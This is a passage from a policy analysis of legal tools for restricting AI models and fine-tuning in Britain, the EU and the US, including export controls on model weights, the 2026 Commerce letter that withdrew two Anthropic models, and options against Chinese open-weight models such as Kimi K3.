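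Before the act, abuse images were illegal in Britain, but models fine-tuned to produce them weren't. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary AI models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sometimes sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes abuse material, discovered a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

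The offence has no compute threshold. If the person training the model in case B used abuse images, it wouldn't matter that the run was 50,000 times smaller than the EU's one-third threshold, or that nobody else received the model.

The act also protects people who come across such a model innocently. You have a defence if you can prove that you neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was, or that somebody sent it to you unasked and you didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes it once it finds out. This gives hosts a strong reason to act on reports, since a manager who knowingly lets the company keep such a model could also go to prison.

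The government introduced the bill in February 2025, and it became law 14 months later, on 29 April 2026. In July, the official legislation website still marked section 72 as not yet in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists offences involving "image generators" among those already in force, but this may refer to a separate offence of making or supplying tools that create fake intimate images. The Home Office gave police guidance on that offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

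The EU followed on 22 June 2026, when negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a directive that would make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material. The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports that acquiring, possessing or disseminating such a system would also be punishable, with up to two years in prison. The directive covers only systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*.

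The provisional June deal still needed formal approval from both institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. Because a directive doesn't create crimes by itself, each country would then have to write the offences into its own criminal law, which usually takes a year or more.

### Why the offence works, and whether a fine-tuning ban would

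The British offence covers only models made or adapted to create child abuse images. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to adapt a model for this purpose. For the few who do, the act gives defences to police officers, intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, and lets ministers authorise other organisations to hold such models for testing. An ordinary image generator isn't made for this purpose, even if somebody can misuse it, so the government could promise that the offence would not criminalise AI developers.

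Prosecutors can also prove the offence without police catching anyone in the act of training. Police who seize a computer can find the model, the images used to train it and the pictures it produced. If the seller advertised what the model was for, the advertisement is evidence too. Police will often be searching the computer already because the images themselves are illegal.

A general ban on fine-tuning would lack both features. People fine-tune models to handle neglected languages, summarise medical notes and write better code, so training a model is almost no evidence of a person's intentions. The model file is also poor evidence. An expert can compare it with the original and show that someone changed the weights, but the weights don't record when the training happened or how much computation it took. A defendant could say that the training finished before the pause began, and prosecutors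 would need cloud records or messages to prove otherwise.

Banning possession would be harsher still. Hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models are already in circulation, and their users would immediately become criminals unless the law exempted older copies. An exemption would bring back the problem of proving when somebody made the file.

A ban on adapting models for hacking would be more workable, and Britain already has part of one. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or adapt a program or data intending that somebody will use it to commit a hacking offence. That would cover a criminal who did case B's training to break into company networks, but not a security firm that did the same training to test its clients' defences, because the firm has no criminal intent.

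During a pause, a government might want to stop the security firm too, since anyone could misuse the resulting model if it leaked. It could criminalise publishing a fine-tuned model knowing that it scores above a set level on a named hacking test. Experts could prove the score by running the model. Legislators would still have to let approved defenders share such models, and prosecutors would have to show that the fine-tuner knew the score, which is hard if the fine-tuner never ran the test. The offence would also have to be in force before the trigger. Britain took 14 months to pass a far less controversial offence, and open models would probably have caught up in that time.

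### Whether a ban would bind only the law-abiding

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks governments give up on bans too easily. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he opposes a general ban on open models but argues that compulsory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. To use a banned model, he says, people would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. Those who persisted would have to use it covertly, which most companies and ordinary users wouldn't do.

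MacCarthy quotes an objection from Tony Peng, an AI reporter. Peng says published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws.

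The gun comparison is the weakest, because nobody can copy a gun for free, whereas one person who keeps a banned model can supply everyone else. Child abuse material is a better comparison, since it also consists of files, and it suggests that both men are partly right. Nearly every country bans it and the big hosts remove it, yet the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of such material in 2025, 7% more than the year before, so a ban plainly doesn't make files disappear. But there would surely be a lot more if anyone could legally post it on a popular website, though nobody knows how much.

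MacCarthy goes too far in saying that people would have to use a platform or a big cloud company. That is nearly true of a trillion-parameter model, which few people can run at home, but somebody can get a 70-billion-parameter model by BitTorrent and run it on a workstation. He concedes that US law can't easily reach servers and customers abroad, and he proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the US against child pornography networks and online scams.

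Kristian Stout (2026) draws nearly the opposite policy conclusion in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. He argues that weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already everywhere, so restricting them would burden safety research and cheap defensive tools while denying little to a determined rival. He would rather regulate companies that give customers access to models, because those companies can see suspicious accounts and unusual queries. He also expects courts to view restrictions on services and transactions more favorably.

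The two positions are closer than they appear, because MacCarthy's ban would work mainly through hosts and cloud providers, which are services. Telling a cloud provider not to run a named model for its customers would fit Stout's legal reasoning fairly well, although he would dislike the aim. But Stout's preferred remedy depends on a company monitoring queries, and no company does this when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

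A leaky ban could do a lot against people with little skill, who would otherwise find a capable hacking model on the first page of search results and rent a machine to run it, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service or an organised criminal group, which would keep its own copies. The ban would also take the model away from defenders, though a government could limit this by licensing security teams to keep using it.

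Among fine-tuners, a ban would mainly affect companies with a reputation to protect. The start-up in case B has investors, a bank account and customers, so it would probably obey a ban even though nobody could see it training. A hobbyist with a workstation graphics card and a copy of the same model could ignore the ban, finish the training in ten days and send the 33-megabyte result to anyone who asked.

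## US export controls and open release, 2025 to 2026

A ban like the one MacCarthy proposes would probably need an act of Congress, but the Commerce Department can impose an export control within hours. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting it to the engineer's home country.

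### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these controls to model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries could often receive such weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to anyone else.

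BIS reasoned that a single leak of model weights could be permanent, so it controlled where the weights went and placed no new limits on foreigners' use of hosted models.

The rule did not restrict open-weight models, even though publishing weights makes them available worldwide at once. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks, including safety research by small independent groups and translation tools from small companies among those benefits. Like NTIA, it promised to keep monitoring open models.

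Under the exemption, a US company with a closed model above the threshold could have posted the model's files online for anyone to download without a licence. But it would have needed a licence to send the same files to a Brazilian firm, and would probably not have got one. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. One powerful open release would therefore have lifted the controls on many closed models too.

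On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding this rule and would not enforce it. An announcement can't repeal a regulation, so the rule's text remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government never enforced it. Some sources say the government rescinded the rule and others say it merely stopped enforcing it because they refer to different dates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the formal rescission removed the entry for model weights from the list of controlled items, though a few provisions on chips survived.

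In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the Trump administration also opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce uses an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, to restrict sales to particular customers.

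The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was much broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

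The two sides disagreed about the danger, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made the model work as a cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the partner had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

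Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- 15 CFR 744.22, one of BIS's own regulations, lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

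Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But nobody had previously used these provisions to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also shut out Canadians and Germans.

On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it kept Fable 5 blocked. The same day, OpenAI began releasing new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request but without a letter. On 1 July, the government lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

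*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. An industry-wide pause would have the same problem unless Commerce sent is-informed letters to every US developer with a comparable model. These letters are also secret, so a developer that hadn't received one couldn't learn from its rivals' letters what level of capability worried the government.

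### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic didn't sue, but its customer Legion did. According to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion is a US legal-technology company with developers in Canada. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that on 23 June Legion asked a federal court in Washington to restore its access while it challenged the order. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

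No ruling in the case has been reported. Legion got its access back eight days after it sued, so it probably has little left to ask the court for. Courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, though they can continue if the government voluntarily stopped the challenged action and could easily resume it. Unless the judge applies that exception, a court may never decide whether the first use of export controls to withdraw an AI model was legal.

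### Why hosted access is a weak case and weights a stronger one

Legion's strongest point is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A deemed export requires somebody to "release" technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends prompts and receives answers but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

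BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, the regulations exempt object code from the deemed-export rule even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source code.

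Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that working attack code might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify controlling the model's dangerous answers. To block every foreign user from every use of the model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

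Weights raise fewer of these difficulties. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says a hosted model sends "access to capability rather than possession of technology" across borders. Someone in Shanghai who downloads an open model also possesses its weights.

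The letter's second ground would also apply more strongly to an open release. Anthropic could have tried to keep Chinese and Russian intelligence services from using its hosted models by blocking suspicious accounts. A developer that publishes weights can't exclude anyone, so those services will almost certainly get the model.

However, if the government tells a court that weights are "technology", meaning a kind of information, the developer can more easily argue that the First Amendment protects them. Commerce could call weights software instead, since sending controlled software abroad is also an export.

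### What the published exclusion covers

A letter to the developer in case A would face an obstacle that the letter to Anthropic didn't, because the regulations generally don't apply to material that is already public. This published exclusion, set out in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers technology or software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including by posting it on a public website.

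Section 744.22 applies only to items covered by the regulations. A model whose weights are already on Hugging Face under the MIT licence is no longer covered, so an is-informed letter cannot restrict it.

Export controls cover unreleased weights because nobody has made them public yet. Before a launch, developers often send the weights to cloud companies, chipmakers and outside testers so that the model runs well at release. Commerce could clearly require a licence for any of those transfers that went abroad or to a foreign national.

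The exclusion does cover some transfers before publication. An author needs no licence to send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign journal's reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research or to the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. A university might argue that this provision covers its weights. A company preparing a commercial launch would find that harder to argue, since it isn't submitting anything for acceptance.

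Published material must also be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." A developer that forbids redistribution, or gives the files only to people it has vetted, may therefore not have published them. Its model would then stay under export control, while a model put online with no conditions would not. During a pause, this would favor the less careful developer.

The government also could not easily avoid the exclusion by classifying the weights. Section 734.7 covers only unclassified material, but the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and case A's weights belong to a private company.

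### Whether a letter could forbid the upload itself

The hardest question is how the law treats the moment of posting. Commerce would argue that case A's weights remain controlled until the public can download them, because section 734.7 uses the phrase "has been made available". On that reading, a developer that receives a letter before posting the weights needs a licence to give them to foreigners, and it can't escape that requirement by posting them without one.

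The developer would reply that the weights stop being subject to the regulations the moment a foreigner can first download them, so no controlled item ever crosses a border. Section 734.7 contains no requirement to get permission before publishing. When Commerce has wanted to keep control of software posted online, it has written an explicit exception.

The developer's reading seems better. If a letter could stop any company from publishing any unreleased software, the exclusion would not protect anyone whose plans the government learned of before publication. Courts would also be wary of Commerce's reading because ordering one publisher not to publish looks like a prior restraint.

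The letter might work anyway. Deliberately violating the export rules is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and few company lawyers would advise a client to risk that to test a disputed reading of the rules. Anthropic had good arguments in June and still complied within hours. Complying would be easier for the developer in case A, which would only have to leave its files where they were. But a small company devoted to open models, or one that had already announced a release date, might contest the letter.

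### Adding weights to the exceptions

Commerce could remove much of the doubt by changing the regulation. Section 734.7 already has two exceptions, both for files that people can run.

One rule keeps certain encryption software under export control even after publication. It is a milder remnant of the rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s. A developer can usually remove its software from control by publishing the source code and, for unusual kinds of encryption, notifying the government.

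The other exception covers files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. Commerce added it in January 2020, when it took over control of many gun exports from the State Department. The exception depends on what the file does, which an expert can check, and not on the publisher's opinions or purpose.

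An exception for weights could follow the same pattern by covering models that score above a set level on a named hacking test. Commerce would have to make three changes:

- add a paragraph to section 734.7 saying that such weights stay under control after somebody posts them
- require a licence to export them, since the entry for model weights disappeared in November
- state that putting them online counts as an export, as it already does for encryption software unless the uploader takes adequate steps to keep people abroad from downloading it.

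Mayer Brown points to category 0Y521 as a quick way to impose the licence requirement. Commerce uses this holding category for items it wants to control before it has decided how to classify them. In 2020, it listed software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. A listing lasts one year unless Commerce renews it, which would suit a temporary pause. Unlike a secret letter, a listing would also let all developers see the threshold.

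### How fast Commerce could write the rule

Unlike most agencies, BIS can issue final export control rules without giving prior notice or asking for public comments. It relied on 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) to do this in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on 9 November, the day it was due to be published. The rule that ended the Diffusion Rule became public on Monday 16 November and took effect that Thursday. BIS is accepting comments on it until January.

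If officials had the text ready, they could put an exception for weights into force within about a week, compared with up to 240 days for the ordinary steps of a major rule. The slow part is deciding what to control. BIS spent about a year studying the matter with other agencies before it issued the Diffusion Rule, so it would have to choose its hacking test and passing score before the trigger.

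Even three days' notice could be too long, because the developer in case A might see the draft on Monday and publish its weights on Tuesday. The new paragraph could then bar the developer from continuing to distribute the files from its own page, but other people would already have copies. Commerce would do better to send letters to the known developers first and publish the rule while those developers waited. The letters would probably hold up, since they would have to withstand legal challenge for only a few days.

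A developer would also have trouble challenging the rule in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. The developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Act or violated the Constitution. The first argument would be serious because the Act never mentions AI models, and the second because a licence to publish would need the safeguards that Vagle recommends.

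### Case A under export law

The Diffusion Rule wouldn't have affected case A even if BIS had enforced it, because the model is below the threshold and its developer planned to publish it. A letter has no such limits, because Commerce can name any model in it.

Suppose another company reports a dangerous finding on a Friday and case A's release is due in ten days. Commerce could send a letter that evening. The following week, it could publish a prepared rule that removes the exclusion if the model scores above the threshold. CAISI would test the model, and Commerce would then grant or refuse a licence. If the model scored below the threshold, Commerce could withdraw the letter, and the release might be delayed by only a few days.

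Without a prepared rule, Commerce would have to rely on the letter alone for weeks or months. It would then be asking a court to accept that the regulations let it forbid publication, although their text excludes published software.

Export law restricts sending things abroad and to foreign nationals, so the developer could in theory offer the weights to Americans only. In practice, it would have to check the nationality of every downloader, and any of them could pass the files on. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, even though they had accounts. An export rule on open weights would therefore amount to a ban on publishing them. That would make the rule useful in a pause, but it is also what a court would examine most closely.

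### Emergency powers and "informational materials"

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can also declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department uses IEEPA to run sanctions. The Harvard essay notes that the department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so IEEPA reaches hosted services more clearly than the export regulations do.

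The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is much less useful for restricting publication. Since 1988, the Berman Amendment has barred the president from using it to restrict trade in "informational materials". Congress wanted to keep sanctions from blocking books, films and other works, and later extended the protection to any format or medium. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to restrict TikTok.

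Legion argues in its complaint that the amendment protects Fable, and according to the Harvard essay, the model and its answers are arguably informational materials. Open weights have a somewhat better claim to protection than a hosted service, because the developer hands over a finished file for anyone to keep. The statute's examples include CD-ROMs, which Paradis compared with weights. The government would answer that people use weights as a tool. It might also invoke an exception for some material that export law controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons.

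IEEPA would be a poor choice for case A even without the Berman Amendment. An American company that publishes its own weights isn't obviously dealing in foreign property, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Harvard essay also considers an existing emergency order on communications technology, but that order concerns imports from foreign adversaries. The Export Control Reform Act contains no Berman Amendment, which is a good reason for officials to use that act instead of IEEPA.

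### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at "the right chokepoints". Under current law, the best chokepoint is the period before publication, when even a disputed letter may stop a release.

Export controls can also restrict chips, which are physical goods that cannot be copied as model weights can. The exclusion for published material does not apply to them. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Controls of this kind could slow a big training run or make a trillion-parameter model harder to run at scale. They would take months to have much effect because data centres already have chips.

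### Why fine-tuning at home escapes

Export law applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. If the start-up in case B is American, it can download a public model, train it on rented chips in Ohio and use the result in its own office without exporting anything. The firm in case C can do the same at a much larger scale.

The altered weights are unpublished, so the regulations apply to them. If the start-up emailed its 33-megabyte add-on to a colleague in Toronto, that would be an export. Commerce could require a licence for it by letter, but only if it knew about the start-up and its model. If the start-up published the add-on instead, the exclusion for published weights would apply again. An exception to that exclusion for weights with dangerous skills would keep the add-on under the regulations after publication, but the training would remain lawful.

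BIS didn't want to restrict ordinary fine-tuning, even when it wrote controls on model weights. The Diffusion Rule let people add at least 2×10^25 FLOP of training to a published model without making the result subject to export controls. That much training costs about $28 million at $2 per chip-hour. It uses five times as much compute as the firm in case C used and nearly 500,000 times as much as the start-up used.

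## Chinese open-weight models and the reach of US and Chinese law, 2026

US export rules give the US government little power over a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. This makes case D the hardest for a national pause, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released one of them, Kimi K3, which started a dispute in Washington over whether Americans should be allowed to use these models.

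### The fight over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models.

Within days, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving an old plan to ban Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department considered in 2025 putting DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Officials also drafted an executive order that would have made US companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. They shelved both ideas after colleagues objected to the likely effect on markets.

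Shortly before the weights came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had broken US export controls by using Nvidia chips. Moonshot denied the distillation. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Claude Fable 5 had come out too late to have contributed much to K3's training.

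These accusations were about theft and smuggling, and would have been just as serious if K3 had been harmless. They would be poor grounds for a pause because they wouldn't apply to a dangerous model that a Chinese company had developed on its own and trained on legally bought chips.

Industry objected quickly. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that the letter never mentions China and that none of the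 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

OpenAI and Google soon signed too, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 200 start-ups separately appealed to Trump, warning that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business.

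Many of these companies stood to lose money from a ban. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models create customers for Nvidia's chips and lower costs for companies like Replit that build products on other firms' models. Their arguments may still be right, but the number of companies on the list is little evidence of whether the models are safe.

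### Anthropic's position

Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

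Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

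Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on chips and distillation, because they would slow its Chinese competitors. Just Security suggests that enforcing the distillation rules would amount to an indirect ban on Chinese models. The testing proposal is less open to the criticism that it serves Anthropic's interests, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models.

### What the government had done by December

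Neither Commerce nor the Treasury appears to have carried out its threat against Moonshot by early December. In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, but an advisory doesn't forbid anything.

According to Morrison Foerster, Commerce's rule of 19 November on overseas data centres also requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, though many US-owned buyers are exempt. Later that month Commerce added seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List. One was a subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen open models, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives suspected diversion of chips as the reason.

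Politics can delay additions to the Entity List even when the law allows them to be made quickly. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list in 2025. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's (2026) June report, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

### Whether the Entity List stops downloads

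An Entity List designation restricts what people may send to the listed company. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the November entries, which require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). The Commerce Department reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", so it will usually refuse them.

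Putting a Chinese laboratory on the US Entity List does not stop Americans from receiving what it has made, including free model weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face, an American company, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July 2026, and anyone can still download GLM-5.3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that listing the Chinese laboratories would have "effectively banned" US companies from using their models without a licence, which is wrong for free weights.

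A designation would stop some cooperation. An American chipmaker would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished engineering files that help K3 run faster, and an American fine-tuner would need one to email improved weights back to Moonshot. Neither would need a licence to post the same material publicly, because the rules exclude published material. Losing American equipment might also slow Moonshot's next model, although exporting advanced chips to China already requires a licence.

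A Just Security article favors having American companies take complaints about stolen technology to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. That wouldn't work for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in ClearCorrect v. ITC (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent electronically.

### Treasury sanctions

Blocking sanctions go much further than the Entity List. They freeze a company's property in the United States and bar Americans from almost all dealings with it. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American company could no longer pay for the hosted version of K3 or offer the model under a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot.

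Sanctions could also affect open-weight models that aren't free for everyone to use. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A large American company couldn't lawfully negotiate one with a sanctioned developer.

It is less clear whether sanctions would cover a free download that involves no payment or contact with the developer. The Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials may apply. The closest precedent involves Tornado Cash, a service that mixed cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. After sanctioning it in 2022, the Treasury told Americans that they could still copy its open-source code and post it online. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't block the parts of the software that nobody could alter or control any more, because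 they weren't property.

Moonshot can't control downloaded copies of K3 either. But it may own the copyright in the weights, and people use them under its licence, so the Treasury would have a better argument than it had with Tornado Cash. The start-up in case B could probably keep fine-tuning a free Chinese model it already had. A bank or a large cloud provider might drop the model anyway to avoid the legal risk.

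### Commerce's rules on foreign technology

The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules come closest to allowing a domestic ban. They rest on Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019. As Harvard Law Review explains, the order declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It lets Commerce bar Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using technology from companies under an adversary's jurisdiction if the technology poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

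Unlike an Entity List designation, an order under these rules could forbid use inside the United States. In 2024, Commerce used them against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department banned new sales to Americans and, a few months later, updates, but let existing customers keep using the software without penalty. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working, so a similar ban would have little effect on people who already had the weights.

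Commerce could do more by directing orders at hosts and cloud providers. K3 needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most American users would have to rent. An order that stopped cloud companies from running K3 would therefore end most use and fine-tuning of it in the United States. The same order would restrict a 70-billion-parameter Chinese model much less, because people can fine-tune it at home.

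Altered models are a harder problem. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, or a Chinese model that a US start-up has improved. The Commerce Department would have to decide how much American fine-tuning makes a Chinese model American. If the threshold were low, companies could escape the ban with a cheap training run. Without a threshold, a product could remain banned after years of American work.

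Restrictions under Executive Order 13873 would probably be challenged in court. The order is based on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment would be an obstacle here too. Americans also have some right to receive material from abroad. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

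The government's best precedent for restricting Chinese open-weight models is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on the danger that China could collect data on Americans. A model running on an American company's own server doesn't need to send any data to China, so the government would have to prove a different danger, such as the model's ability to help with hacking.

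These rules are also slow to apply. Commerce investigated Kaspersky for years before it acted. An order against a named model could be quicker if officials had prepared the evidence, but in case D it would still come after the release, because the rules don't require a company in Beijing to keep its model files private.

### Procurement bans

A government can refuse to use Chinese models and require its contractors to do the same. The US Defense Department already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, according to a Republican senator's letter to the Commerce Secretary dated 29 July (Cotton, 2026). Cotton proposed extending the ban to other Chinese models and to all federal contractors. He wrote that defence companies use the coding tool Cursor, whose agent is built on a Chinese model, Kimi.

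The effect would depend on the wording. A ban on using Chinese models in work for the government would let a contractor use them for its other customers. A ban covering the whole company would prohibit that too, and could lead software suppliers to drop Chinese models to keep selling to contractors. Either version could forbid fine-tuning as well as use. Neither would affect the start-up in case B unless it worked for the government or sold to a contractor.

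| Tool | What it forbids | Downloading free weights | Fine-tuning a copy in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Unlicensed exports to the company | Allowed | Allowed |
| Treasury sanctions | Payments to the company and most other dealings with it | Unclear | Probably allowed if the user already has the weights |
| Commerce's technology rules | Whatever acquisition or use Commerce names | Commerce could try to forbid it | Commerce could try to forbid it |
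| Procurement ban | Use by agencies and contractors | Allowed for everyone else | Allowed for everyone else |

### The House committees' report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their main finding was that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models. The chairmen concluded that the United States had no competitive open alternative.

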